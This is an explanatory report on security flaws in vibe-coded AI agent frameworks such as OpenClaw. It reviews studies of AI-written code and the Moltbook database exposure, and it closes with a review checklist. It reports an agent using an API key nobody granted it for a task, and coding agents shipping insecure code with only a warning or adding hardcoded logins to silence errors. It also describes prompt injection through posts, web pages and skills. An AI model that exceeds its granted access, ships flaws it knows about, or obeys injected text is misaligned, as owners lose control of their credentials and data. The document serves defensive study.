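# Security of AI agent frameworks built with vibe coding: exposed credentials, missing privacy protections and the attack surface of agents

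## Vibe coding and the parts of an agent framework

In vibe coding, a person describes a program in plain language and an AI writes nearly all of the code, with little human review. An agent framework is software that lets a language model take actions such as running commands, reading files and sending messages. Some developers now build and extend agent frameworks mostly through vibe coding, which creates a security problem. An agent framework holds the credentials for its owner's accounts and also reads text sent by strangers. If the framework was vibe-coded, no person may have read the code that keeps that text away from the credentials.

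The most visible example is OpenClaw, an open-source framework that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger started in November 2025.

### What counts as vibe coding

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" in a post on X in February 2025. The software engineer Martin Fowler reprints the post in full in *Vibe Coding* (2026). Karpathy described speaking requests aloud to a coding tool, accepting every change without reading it, and pasting error messages back in without comment, which usually fixed them. When the AI could not fix a bug, he worked around it or asked for random changes until it went away. The code grew beyond his usual comprehension. He thought this acceptable for "throwaway weekend projects".

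Fowler takes the key phrase in the post to be "forget that the code even exists". Many programmers now have a language model write all of their code but still review it and care about its internal structure. Fowler calls this agentic programming and wants to distinguish it from vibe coding, though he concedes that many people already use "vibe coding" for both. In March 2025 Karpathy replied to an article by the programmer Simon Willison (2025) that he rarely went "full out" and more often still looked at the code. According to The Roots of Progress, he has since said that "vibecoding" no longer adequately describes what is possible, and now speaks of agentic engineering.

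The two practices differ in how much of the program a person designed and read, not in the share of code that an AI wrote, which can be close to 100% in both. The finished files don't reliably show this difference, so anyone who has to judge a framework should ask its developers which parts they read before release. Fowler would limit vibe coding to disposable software used only by its author or by a close group who understand the risks. A framework that strangers install and connect to their email is well outside that limit.

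### From language model to agent

A large language model (LLM) by itself takes in text and puts out text. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts Willison's definition of an agent: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." A tool here is a program with a defined set of arguments, such as one that writes a file, searches the web or runs a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). The model's output can include a tool call, which is a structured request to run one of these programs. The surrounding software runs the program and adds the result to the context window, the text the model reads before it produces its next output. The loop continues until the model signals that the task is complete or the software reaches its step limit.

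That surrounding software is the agent framework. Its code, not the model, carries out actions such as opening a file or sending an email, based on the model's output. Any limits on those actions must also be in that code.

"Claw" is becoming a general name for agents like OpenClaw. Willison (2026) describes them as agents that generally run on personal hardware, communicate through messaging services, and can follow direct instructions and schedule tasks. Pirch and colleagues distinguish them from coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which run in more tightly controlled environments. A claw can acquire new abilities from third parties while it has access to its owner's files, email and calendar. The researchers know of no other publicly available kind of agent with a broader attack surface, the set of points where an outsider can put something into a system or get something out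 of it.

### OpenClaw's history and size

Steinberger had founded the company behind PSPDFKit, software for displaying PDF files. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for OpenClaw*, he recalls connecting WhatsApp to Claude Code in about an hour because the assistant he wanted did not exist. He first called the result WhatsApp Relay, then Clawdus, then Clawdbot. As the project became popular, Anthropic, whose model is named Claude, asked him to change the name. According to *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026), it became Moltbot in January 2026 and OpenClaw on January 29.

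During the first of those two renamings, Steinberger gave up the old account name on X about five seconds before he could claim it again from a second account. In those seconds, someone took it and used it to promote crypto tokens and spread malware. He lost his GitHub account name in much the same way, and then a package name on npm, the registry from which developers install JavaScript code. Users who searched for the project under its old name could land on an attacker's page.

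Moltbook, a vibe-coded, Reddit-style social network where such agents post and reply to one another, appeared during the brief Moltbot period. It spread quickly through screenshots of agents apparently scheming against humans, though people had probably prompted many of them. The site soon leaked its users' credentials.

In February 2026 Steinberger announced on his website, steipete, that he was joining OpenAI and that OpenClaw would move to a foundation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would continue to support the project (Fortune, 2026). By July the foundation was running, and OpenClaw announced that it was now a non-profit with a full-time team. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw at one* (2026), from late November, names Vincent Koc as the foundation's chief architect.

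The number of people who use OpenClaw is harder to determine. Pirch and colleagues counted more than 360,000 stars on GitHub in May 2026, making it the sixth most-starred project there, but a star is only a bookmark. The foundation's announcement gave a figure of 4.5 million "new claws" a week, and ClawBeat's *Peter Steinberger Almost Deleted OpenClaw. Then 4.7 Million People Downloaded It* (2026) reported 4.7 million downloads in one week. The two figures are so close that the first probably counts downloads too. Download counts include updates, repeat installations and automated builds, so neither figure is a count of users, although ClawBeat's headline treats each download as a person.

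### Who wrote the code, and who read it

In October 2025, shortly before the first prototype of OpenClaw, Steinberger wrote in a post quoted in Conffab's *Just Talk To It* that agentic engineering "now writes pretty much 100% of my code". He said of OpenClaw on the Lex Fridman Podcast in February 2026 that "most of it is built by Codex", OpenAI's coding agent. According to a January interview transcribed in Metacast's *The creator of Clawd* (2026), he was running between five and ten agents in parallel and made more than 6,600 commits (saved sets of changes) that month.

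He read only part of what they produced. One post on steipete is subtitled "Why I stopped reading code and started watching it stream by". In the January interview he described a change of about 15,000 lines that moved the project to a plugin architecture. He said he cared a lot about the structure but did not read all the code. He compared his role to an architect's and left the line-by-line understanding to Codex.

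In February he said, more narrowly, that he doesn't read the "boring parts", meaning code that converts data from one form to another or aligns a button on a page. He reads code that touches the database, and he looks over pull requests, the changes that outsiders propose, because one could be malicious. For the rest, he relies heavily on tests that the agents write and run themselves.

Steinberger rejects the label, telling Fridman, "I actually think vibe coding is a slur." He calls his daytime work agentic engineering but admits to vibe coding after three in the morning and regretting it the next day. He has a point under Fowler's strict definition, since an experienced engineer designed the system and read some of the code. OpenClaw does qualify under the looser definition, in which an AI writes nearly all of the code and people review little of it. Steinberger's remarks describe his habits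 but do not show how much of the code he read, and they do not cover the other contributors. Many of the pull requests came from people who had never written software.

Code that seems boring can contain security checks. Steinberger describes OpenClaw as mostly plumbing that receives text from a model, saves it, and sends it to WhatsApp or Slack in a different format. In many applications, a mistake in such code garbles a page, but in an agent framework the same code also checks who sent a message and which commands may run. Suwansathit and colleagues found these checks scattered across every layer of OpenClaw. A test that confirms that the owner's message arrives doesn't show whether a stranger's message would also get through.

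### Some security vocabulary

A credential is a key, token or password that gives its holder access to an account or service. The service usually checks only the credential, so a stolen copy works as well as the original until the owner cancels it. The most common kind for agents is the API key, a long string that lets a program use an online service at the key owner's expense.

A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one. A chat message from a stranger crosses a trust boundary when it reaches a program that can run commands, so something has to check it there. In January 2026 Steinberger put his own agent, which had full access to his computer, on a public Discord server. He had not yet built a sandbox, a confined environment that limits which files, programs and networks a process can reach. His only barrier was a prompt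 that told the model to listen only to him. People tried to hack it. Pirch and colleagues explain that such a barrier is weak because prompt instructions work only through the model, and later text in the context window can override them.

An advisory is a published notice of a vulnerability and its fix. It typically lists the affected versions and the first safe one, so users can tell whether to update. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number is a public identifier for one vulnerability and lets organisations and scanning tools refer to the same flaw. Not every advisory has a CVE number, which helps explain how OpenClaw could have 470 advisories by mid-April 2026 in one count and "over 100 CVEs" in another.

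### The seven components

Suwansathit and colleagues divide OpenClaw into seven interacting parts. The last column below marks the credentials that each part typically holds or can reach.

| Component | What it does | Credentials within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Channels | Receive messages from apps such as Telegram, Discord and Slack, and send the replies | Tokens for the messaging accounts |
| Gateway | Authenticates connections and passes requests between all other parts | Tokens that admit the other parts |
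| Skills | Extend the agent with packages of written instructions, sometimes with scripts | Keys for any service that a skill uses |
| Agent runtime | Assembles the model's input, runs the loop and dispatches tool calls | Keys for the model provider |
| Memory | Keeps conversation history and long-term notes | Any secret that someone has typed into a chat |
| Model provider | Runs the model and returns its output | Any secret in the text it receives |
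| Local execution | Runs commands on the owner's machine | Whatever the owner's files contain |

### One message, from arrival to reply

Pirch and colleagues trace a harmless request through an agent of this type: "Document the weather forecast for next week in a spreadsheet." The owner of an OpenClaw agent might send this request over Telegram.

The Telegram adapter, one of about fifteen in the channel system, receives the message. Outside text first enters here, since anyone who finds the account can write to it. The adapter checks the sender against an allowlist and blocks anyone who isn't on it. OpenClaw's README describes a pairing procedure in which the owner must approve a new sender with a code before that sender joins the list. The adapter then identifies the message's conversation and passes the message to the gateway.

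The gateway puts the message in a queue so that two messages for the same conversation do not collide, and then starts a run of the agent. It has to rely on the adapter to identify the sender correctly. Every other component connects through the gateway, so an attacker who controls it can reach them all.

Next the agent runtime builds the context window. It combines the owner's request with earlier conversation and stored facts from memory (in this case the owner's location), descriptions of the available tools, and the instructions of the installed skills. Those instructions are a second entry point for outside text, because third parties write many of the skills and the runtime trusts the instructions in any skill it loads. The model therefore reads the owner's request in the same block of text as material from several other authors.

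The runtime selects a stored key for the model provider and sends the whole block. Unless the owner runs a model locally, the text leaves the machine, including anything private in it. The provider returns a tool call for the weather service. The runtime can make this web request itself, and it appends the answer to the text for the next round, so outside text enters a third time. A forecast is harmless, but web pages and emails enter the same way, and an outsider can plant text in them that the model treats as an instruction. This is called prompt injection.

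In the second round, the model has the forecast and outputs a tool call to create the spreadsheet. If this requires a shell command, the runtime sends the request back through the gateway to the local execution process on the owner's machine. That process checks the command against an allowlist, checks whether the owner has approved it, and runs it. A sandboxed command runs inside a container, an isolated environment with its own view of the file system. Without a sandbox, the command runs directly on the machine, with full access to files and other processes.

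Steinberger saw how much that access can include on a trip to Morocco, when he sent his agent a voice message even though he had never built support for them. The agent inspected the file, converted the audio, found an OpenAI key on his computer and used it to have OpenAI transcribe the recording. He was delighted, and the improvisation is impressive, but the agent used a credential that nobody had given it for the task, just because it could access the key.

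Once the spreadsheet exists, the model signals that it has finished. The runtime prepares a reply, and the gateway passes it to the Telegram adapter for delivery. The full record of the run contains more than the owner sees, including tool results and intermediate output. Pirch and colleagues warn that sensitive data can appear in those intermediate messages. How much of the record reaches the chat depends on the gateway, the channel and the verbosity setting.

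## How many security flaws AI-written applications contain, and why

The best available data on how often vibe-coded programs contain security flaws comes from web applications, the main product of vibe coding. In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) audited 200 AI-written applications live on the internet and found at least one exploitable flaw in 182 of them.

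### The audit of 200 live applications

The researchers searched GitHub for traces of two AI tools, Claude Code and Lovable (a platform that builds web applications from descriptions), and found 74,800 projects. They removed tutorials and projects that were very small or very large, then kept the 9,041 in which an AI had made the first commit and at least 90% of all commits and lines. The median project had 8,254 lines of code and 8.4 days between its first and last commits. Web applications made up 96% of the projects. The researchers drew a random sample of 200 from the 984 web applications that were live.

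The 90% rule does not identify who read the code, so some of the 200 may have had a careful human reviewer. Deng and colleagues think this is unlikely for most of them because the development periods were short and intense.

The researchers had AI agents audit each application four times. They ran GitHub Copilot with GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, each under two different sets of security instructions, so that one combination might catch what another missed. The audits produced 11,150 reports. Merging duplicates and dropping flaws that AI had not introduced left 2,125 candidates. Another agent then checked whether an outsider's input could reach the flawed code and tried a harmless probe on the live site, which left 1,287. Two of the researchers examined each of these separately and confirmed the 1,186 that both judged exploitable. Validation removed 44% of the merged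 candidates, so anyone who has an AI audit a program should expect many false alarms.

The researchers also looked for flaws the audit had missed. Two outside experts reviewed 20 of the applications without seeing the results and found no new flaws, although a sample of 20 can only show that the miss rate is probably below 15%. On Juice Shop, a practice application with deliberate flaws, the audit method found 95.7% of the known flaws.

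The 182 flawed applications make up 91.0% of the sample, and the median flawed application had six flaws. The researchers rated 65.77% of all flaws critical or high. Three kinds account for 60.2% of the total:

- Broken access control, in which the program lets people read or change things they have no right to, made up 28.6% of the flaws and affected 64% of the applications.
- Injection, in which outside input ends up running as code or as part of a database query, made up 16.8% and affected 54%.
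- Authentication failures, in which the program wrongly accepts someone's identity, made up 14.8% and affected 51.5%.

All of these mistakes occur at trust boundaries. In an agent framework, they would affect the checks on who sent a message and what command it leads to.

### An estimate for a program of 8,000 lines

Deng and colleagues also report how the number of flaws varies with the size of the program.

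| Lines of code | Applications | Flaws per application | Flaws per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5,000 | 15 | 2.13 | 0.85 |
| 5,000 to 8,000 | 78 | 4.31 | 0.67 |
| 8,000 to 20,000 | 83 | 6.28 | 0.53 |
| Over 20,000 | 24 | 12.38 | 0.22 |
| All | 200 | 5.93 | 0.41 |

A program of 8,000 lines is on the boundary between two rows. The lower row gives 8 × 0.53 = 4.2 flaws and the upper row gives 8 × 0.67 = 5.4, so four or five is a reasonable estimate. If 65.77% of them are critical or high severity, about three are serious. The overall density of 0.41 flaws per 1,000 lines would give only 3.3, but a few very large programs pull that density down.

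The estimate is an average, and individual programs vary widely. The audit found no flaws in 9% of the whole sample, and the middle half of the flawed applications had roughly three to nine each. A developer can't use the estimate to locate flaws or to judge whether one of them exposes everything. The estimate also comes from web applications, whereas an agent framework has more kinds of input and more dangerous actions, so its density of flaws could well be different. The decline in density with size may be partly an artefact, if the auditing agents searched large programs less thoroughly.

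### Eight ways the flaws arise

Two of the researchers read the flawed code, its commit history and the surrounding comments, and labelled the cause of each flaw. They identified eight failure modes and grouped them into defects of memory (13.5% of flaws), objective (23.1%) and knowledge (63.4%). The paper gives no severity figure for hallucination, so the 62% below is what remains after subtracting the other modes from the total.

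| Failure mode | Class | Flaws | Critical or high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete change propagation | Memory | 110 | 66% |
| Forgotten obligations | Memory | 50 | 90% |
| Demo-oriented design | Objective | 174 | 79% |
| Function-fix side effects | Objective | 100 | 77% |
| Insecure instructions | Knowledge | 9 | 100% |
| Hallucination | Knowledge | 13 | 62% |
| Hidden security rules | Knowledge | 658 | 58% |
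| User-dependent security | Knowledge | 72 | 67% |

Memory defects occur when a security requirement gets lost as the project grows. In one application, the agent wrote a check for API keys and applied it to a new group of routes (the addresses at which a program accepts requests), but left 11 older request handlers without it, so anyone could still use them. This is incomplete change propagation. It also happens in reverse, when new code bypasses a check that the rest of the program applies. Forgotten obligations are tasks that the agent postponed and never finished. One login route looked up the user by email address and carried a TODO comment about adding a password check once the database had a password field. The application went live without that check, so anyone could log in with just a user's email address.

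Objective defects arise when getting the program to work takes priority over making it safe. In demo-oriented design, the shortcut is part of the plan. One application kept login tokens in the browser, "encrypted" with an encoding that anyone can reverse; according to a comment, this was for a demo. Function-fix side effects appear during debugging. For example, when a login through the database service Supabase kept failing, an agent added a second login route with a fixed username and password, which removed the error but also the protection.

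The knowledge class covers security requirements that neither the user nor the agent recognised or handled correctly. Its smallest mode is insecure instructions. In one example, the agent followed an instruction in the project's guidance file to disguise an OpenAI key with a Caesar cipher, which only shifts each character, and then publish it with the code. In a case of hallucination, the code called an encryption function that does not exist. The error handling hid the failure, and the program kept storing secrets without effective encryption.

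Violations of hidden security rules account for 55.5% of all flaws. Requests seldom mention these rules, and normal use does not reveal when an application breaks them. Examples include hashing passwords, checking permissions on the server, and escaping text (turning special characters into harmless ones) before showing it on a page. One application inserted an outside service's response into a page without escaping it, so an attacker could have run code in a visitor's browser.

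User-dependent security covers steps that the agent leaves to a user who may not know about them. One application exported database backups and relied on the user to keep them out of the public repository. The user committed the backups, which contained names, email addresses and password hashes.

These labels are inferences from the project history. A TODO comment leaves clear evidence of a flaw's cause, but an unsafe request typed into a chat usually leaves none. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that they could detect insecure instructions only when the project kept a record of them. Some of the 658 flaws classified under hidden security rules may therefore have had another cause.

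### Changing the model, the harness or the prompt

The researchers next tested whether a better setup would have prevented the flaws. They selected 70 flaws, covering every mode except hallucination. For each one, they restored the project to its state just before the flaw appeared and asked an agent to build the same feature again. The baseline setup used GPT-5.6 Terra, a mid-range model, with a short non-expert prompt, and seven variants each changed one thing about it. They ran all eight setups three times per flaw, for a total of 1,680 runs.

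| Setup | Runs in which the flaw came back |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 25.7% |
| Weaker model (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 39.5% |
| Stronger model (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 26.2% |
| Harness with added security instructions | 11.9% |
| Prompt asks for code "ready for production" | 11.0% |
| Prompt asks for well-structured code | 22.9% |
| Prompt asks the agent to review its changes | 23.8% |
| Prompt gives detailed technical instructions | 45.7% |

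(The harness is the software around the model, in this case a coding agent's.) Moving from the weak model to the middle one helped about as much as the security instructions did, but the strongest model brought no further gain. The detailed technical prompt produced the worst result. The researchers concluded from the agents' working notes that the agents followed the details literally and used less of their own judgement. This should worry experienced developers, who are the most likely to write such prompts.

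No setup dealt with every cause. The added security instructions cut the return of hidden-rule flaws from 24.2% to 9.1%, but the rate for forgotten obligations stayed at 28.6%. Flaws from hasty bug fixes still came back in 25.9% of runs under each of the two best setups. The three repeats gave different outcomes in 22% of cases, so a single clean result is weak evidence that a setup is safe. These rates concern flaws that had already occurred once, so they do not predict how often an agent will introduce a flaw in new code.

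In 90 of the 434 runs in which the flaw returned, the agent acknowledged the risk but still delivered the insecure code, often with a warning or a comment instead of a fix.

### Asking for security in the prompt

*Vibe Coding and Web Application Security* (Andročec, 2026) tested more explicit instructions than a vague request for production-ready code. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, wrote each of six web applications twice. The two prompts were identical except that one added general security requirements, such as hashing passwords, checking each user's permissions and reading secrets from outside the code. These requirements did not hint at the likely weaknesses of the particular application.

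Scanners and manual tests found 85 candidate flaws, and Andročec confirmed 75 of them. Of these, 51 were in the versions without the security section and 24 in the versions with it. Every application improved, and both critical findings and all eleven high-severity ones were in the versions without the section. But the study is small. One model wrote each version only once, so chance may explain part of the difference, and one person judged all the findings.

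A much larger experiment tempers the result. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (Andročec, 2026) compares 400 applications that two coding agents built from 100 specifications, with and without a security paragraph in the prompt. The paragraph cut scanner findings per application by 35%, with a similar effect in both agents. High-severity findings in the applications' own code fell from 103 to 54. Nobody confirmed the scanner findings by hand.

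However, the total number of high-severity findings rose from 301 to 398. The agents had met the requirements by installing more outside packages, about six per application instead of three, and some of those packages brought in components with published vulnerabilities. The agents even added login or session packages to programs that had no users. Among comparable programs without users, 95% had a login or session package with the security paragraph, compared with 45% without it.

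The choice of package made a large difference. None of the 12 applications that used only alternatives needing no extra build tools had a high-severity package advisory, while all 67 that used one or more of the heavier packages had at least one. The comparison is small and was not part of the original design, but it suggests that prompts should name approved packages as well as the required protections.

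A model may leave out a protection because it cannot write one or because it does not know that the program needs one. To try to separate these explanations and show why asking helps, *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (Farinha, 2026) gave models security requirements from a manual, selected using only the task description. On 59 short Python tasks, the share of programs that passed every security test rose from 44.1% to 78.0%. On 28 larger server applications, the share of working solutions that withstood every attack rose from 65% to 86%. A prompt that named the weaknesses under test did no better, at 85%.

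Much of what Deng and colleagues call a knowledge defect looks like a missing requirement, since the same model could often write the protection once told to. But the number of server applications that both worked and were secure rose only from 17 to 18 of 28. Some stricter programs failed the functional tests, for example because they rejected the short passwords the tests used. Farinha also wrote the manual, so an independent replication would be useful.

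### Whether newer models write safer code

For a 2025 report, Veracode, a company that sells security testing, gave more than 100 AI models 80 selected coding tasks, each of which could be done by a secure or an insecure method. The models introduced a vulnerability in 45% of cases, according to Security Today's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025). This is the source of the most widely quoted figure on the subject, that 45% of AI-generated code is insecure. The result doesn't describe AI-written code in general, because the test included only tasks that offered a choice between a secure and an insecure method.

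Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), the latest edition, gives a failure rate of 44%. The best model, GPT-5.5, passed 68% of the tests, while more than half of the models passed only 50% to 53%. The overall pass rate was 56%, barely changed from 55% in the first edition. The report does not make clear how this fits with its averages of 51% for coding models and 52% for general-purpose ones, which cannot combine to 56% unless they cover different sets of models.

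Results differ greatly by type of flaw. According to Veracode, models passed 83% of the tests for SQL injection, which a standard way of writing database queries prevents. They passed only 15% for cross-site scripting, the flaw in the unescaped web page above. Whether a page has this flaw depends on where its text came from.

In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in newer models. They took 150 real vulnerabilities, removed the code around each one, and asked coding agents to rewrite a function, a file or a larger part of the project. The instructions never mentioned security. The six models produced working code in 73.6% to 91.3% of the resulting 450 tasks. The best of them, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure in 25.1% of the tasks.

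The agents did best on memory safety (34.3% of tasks solved), where the necessary check is close to the code being written. They almost never succeeded when the protection depended on a policy that the instructions left out, such as which data a response may reveal (0.7%) or which addresses the server may contact (2.4%). Adding one sentence that asked for secure code raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 24.7% to 46.2%, but those two types of flaw still had some of the lowest scores.

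The scores are low partly because Wu and colleagues favoured tasks with difficult vulnerabilities. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* reports very different results on 48 other tasks.

In this 2026 paper, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote working and secure code in 86.7% of attempts without being asked to make it secure. A score of 25% or 87% therefore depends as much on the tasks as on the model. Comparisons on the same tasks are more informative, and in those, newer or stronger models have shown modest gains or none.

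Even very recent models can copy flaws from the code around them. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested five agents on 20 tasks in real C and C++ projects. Each task had two versions, one where similar code elsewhere in the project was secure and one where it was insecure. The share of secure solutions was on average 35.4 percentage points lower in the insecure version. The drop was at least 25 points for every model, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In an agent framework with many similar message adapters, a coding agent has plenty of existing code to copy, along with any flaws in it.

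### Counting published vulnerabilities

Benchmarks use artificial tasks, so some researchers count flaws in released software instead. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* lists 78 published vulnerabilities that AI-written code introduced between May 2025 and late March 2026, 43 of them rated critical or high severity. According to *About Vibe Security Radar*, the tracker starts from the commit that fixed a vulnerability, traces the faulty lines back to the commit that introduced them, and searches that commit for the signature of an AI tool. A language model then checks whether the commit caused the flaw.

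The monthly count rose from six in January 2026 to 15 in February and 35 in March, according to InfoSecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. The amount of AI-written code was also growing, so the rise doesn't show that such code became less safe. People are also finding and reporting more vulnerabilities of every kind. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) puts the year's total more than 46% above the original forecast and attributes this partly to AI-assisted discovery.

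The small total also does not show that AI-written code is safe. Many developers remove the signatures or use tools that leave none. A researcher on the project, quoted in The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, estimated the true number at five to ten times the detected one. The available counts end in March 2026, so they do not cover the models of late 2026.

### The missing comparison with human code

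These findings don't establish that AI writes less secure code than people do. Deng and colleagues audited no human-written applications, so they have no human baseline for their 91.0% figure. They cite data from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes a standard list of web security risks. Broken access control affects 3.74% of applications in the OWASP data, against 64% in their sample, but they warn against comparing the two directly because the datasets differ in scope and in the methods used to find flaws. Four AI audits and a manual review might also find many flaws in human-written hobby projects.

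Earlier studies that did include people reached different results. Andročec cites a 2023 experiment by Perry and colleagues in which developers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more confident in it. Also in 2023, Asare, Nagappan and Asokan found that GitHub Copilot repeated a known flaw about a third of the time, but that people did not consistently do better. Both studies tested assistants that are now several generations old. The benchmark by Wu and colleagues also allows a comparison with human developers, but an odd one, because every task comes from a real project whose developers got the security wrong and the original code would therefore score zero.

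A fair comparison would apply the same audit to human-written applications of similar size, age and purpose. But for someone about to release a vibe-coded framework, that comparison matters less than the absolute figure of nine out of ten applications with flaws.

### A review procedure before release

The review should be a separate step after the code is finished. Deng and colleagues found that asking for a self-review in the original prompt reduced returning flaws only from 25.7% to 23.8%. Sun and colleagues got a better result by asking three agents about code the agents had just completed. The agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases on average, but rarely mentioned it unless asked. A different model may be an even better reviewer. When Wu and colleagues tested six models, the best one solved 113 tasks securely, but 198 tasks were solved securely by at least one of the six.

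Automated tools are not enough on their own. Of the 75 findings that Andročec confirmed in the six paired applications, 28 came only from scanners that read the source code, 24 only from scanners that probe the running program, and 11 only from manual testing. Only manual testing confirmed the most serious flaw, which let an attacker forge any user's login token. A person should therefore check the access rules, and an unresolved serious finding should block the release, because a warning in a comment does not protect users.

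The eight failure modes suggest where to look:

1. Read the instructions that the agents worked from, including guidance files in the project. Correct any that ask for something unsafe, because an agent may carry them out faithfully.
2. List every place where the program accepts input, such as routes, message channels and scheduled jobs. For each one, write down who may use it, what input it accepts, what data it may return and which outside addresses it may contact. Then compare the code with the list. This takes the longest, but it targets the hidden rules behind more than half of the flaws.
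3. For each protection in the code, find every other place that needs it, in old code as well as new. Where possible, move the check to a single point that all requests must pass. Repair old flaws before asking an agent for new features, so that it doesn't copy them.
4. Search for "TODO", "FIXME", "temporary", "for now" and "demo". Finish or remove whatever these comments describe.
5. Go through the commit history for fixes to login errors, permission errors and blocked requests. Make sure that each fix repaired the cause and did not simply loosen a check.
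6. Make the protections fail on purpose. If encryption stops working, the program should stop too, and the stored data should be unreadable without the key.
7. List the steps that the program leaves to the person who installs it, such as changing a default password or keeping backups private. Have the program perform each step itself, or refuse to start until someone has done it.
8. Turn each rule from the list of inputs into a test that tries to break it, for example by sending a command from an unapproved account. Run these tests again after every change, because an agent that adds a new route next month may leave out the check.

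## Finding and closing exposed credentials

Code review can remove a flaw before release, but it can't make an exposed key secret again. Moltbook, a social network for agents, exposed its database through one configuration mistake. Its founder wrote on X that AI had produced all of the site's code. In January 2026, the site was sending a database key to each visitor's browser, and the database had no rules limiting what someone with that key could do.

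### Why some keys may sit in a web page

Moltbook stored its data with Supabase, a service that hosts databases and lets programs query them over the web. A Supabase project has two kinds of key. The publishable key identifies the project a request is for, and a developer may put it in a web page, where anyone can read it. The secret key overrides the database's access rules, so it must stay on a server that the developer controls.

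Row-level security makes the publishable key safe. It is a set of database rules that control who may read or change each row. In a table of private messages, for example, a rule might let people read a row only if they sent or received that message. When a request arrives, the database identifies the user from a login token and returns only the rows the rule allows. A visitor who has the publishable key but has not logged in gets an empty list. If row-level security is off, the same key gives access to the whole table.

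The site's own pages request only the rows they need, so they look the same to users whether the database's access rules are on or off. A developer who tests only those pages can release a database that is open to everyone.

### What Wiz found at Moltbook

Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* describes what researchers at the cloud security company found on January 31, 2026. They browsed the site as normal visitors and within minutes found the publishable key in its JavaScript. Exposing this key was not a failure in itself. But when they requested rows from the table of agents, the database returned the agents' login tokens, when it should have returned an empty list or refused the request.

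Moltbook's database exposed about 4.75 million records, including 1.5 million agent tokens. Anyone with an agent's token could post and send messages as that agent. The agents belonged to only about 17,000 owners, an average of roughly 88 each. The database also held 4,060 private conversations between agents, some of which contained OpenAI keys in plain text, so Moltbook's mistake also exposed accounts at OpenAI, an unrelated company.

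Visitors could also change any post on the site. This was arguably worse than the leak, because thousands of agents read those posts, and many had access to their owners' email and files. An attacker could have edited a popular post to put instructions into all of these agents' context windows. Wiz confirmed the access by changing existing posts but does not report any misuse.

Nolan (2026), in *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots*, quotes Gal Nagli of Wiz calling the misconfiguration "a very simple exposure" that Wiz had found in many other vibe-coded applications. The security researcher Jameson O'Reilly found it independently, and the news site 404 Media reported it. If two parties found it within days of the site suddenly becoming popular, others may have found it too and kept quiet.

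### Three hours of repairs

The repair took a little over three hours from first contact. The right-hand column below shows, with hindsight, what each round left exposed.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| 21:48 | Wiz contacts the maintainer through a message on X | Everything |
| 22:06 | Wiz reports the missing rules on the agents table | Everything |
| 23:29 | First fix secures the tables of agents, owners and site administrators | Private messages, notifications, votes and follows; changes to posts; three tables Wiz had not yet found |
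| 00:13 | Second fix secures messages, notifications, votes and follows | Changes to posts; the three tables |
| 00:31 | Wiz discovers that anyone can change posts | The same |
| 00:44 | Third fix blocks the changes | The three tables |
| 00:50 | Wiz finds the three tables, one with 29,631 email addresses | The three tables |
| 01:00 | Last fix secures all tables | Nothing known |

The first two fixes hid tables that should have been private but left posts open to changes. A database controls reading, adding, changing and deleting separately, so even a table that everyone may read needs rules about who may write to it. Posts are meant to be public, so anyone thinking only about leaks had no reason to touch the posts table. After the third fix, Wiz could no longer restore the post it had altered, a good sign that the fix worked.

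The last three tables stayed open because the team was securing tables only as Wiz named them. Wiz had pieced its list together from outside, partly from error messages that revealed real table names. The maintainer could have started by exporting the complete list, enabling row-level security on every table to block all access, and then restoring permissions one at a time. This could have reduced four rounds of fixes to one, although parts of the site would have stopped working in the meantime.

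Every fix in Wiz's timeline changed the access rules. These changes stop further reading but don't invalidate tokens that someone had already copied. For a complete repair, Moltbook would also have to replace all 1.5 million tokens and warn users to cancel any key they had put in a private message, since it could not cancel an OpenAI key for them.

A tool that builds many sites can repeat the same mistake across them. CVE-2025-48757 records insufficient row-level security in the databases behind sites generated by Lovable. According to Deng and colleagues, it let attackers read arbitrary user data without logging in, and it has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Row-level security can be insufficient even when a rule exists. A settings page can show the feature as on when its rule lets everyone read every row, so checking that setting is not enough.

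### Keys in published code

Build tools for modern websites copy configuration values into the JavaScript that browsers download. If those values include a secret key, the tool publishes it too. The fix is to revoke the key, keep its replacement on a server, and have the browser send requests to that server, which performs the actions that require the key.

Some vibe-coded programs disguise credentials instead. In the 200-application audit, one program stored login tokens in base64, which can be decoded without a key. Another encrypted an OpenAI key with a Caesar cipher, and a comment beside it explained the rule. Deng and colleagues found cryptographic failures of some kind in 36.5% of the applications.

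Even strong encryption does not protect a secret if the program ships with the decryption key. A reviewer can check for this by asking whether the published files alone are enough to recover the secret.

Most public counts of leaked credentials come from code repositories. *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), by GitGuardian, which sells secret scanning, reports 28.6 million new secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025, up 34% on the year before. Public commits grew by 43%, so the number of secrets per commit fell slightly. Leaked keys for AI services grew faster than commits, rising 81% to 1,275,105, of which 113,000 were for the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek. GitGuardian also found 24,008 secrets in configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to tools and data.

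Commits co-authored by Claude Code leaked secrets at about twice the average rate, but this does not prove that the tool caused the extra leaks. Its users may build more programs that need keys, or they may be less experienced.

### Secrets in the coding agent's own files

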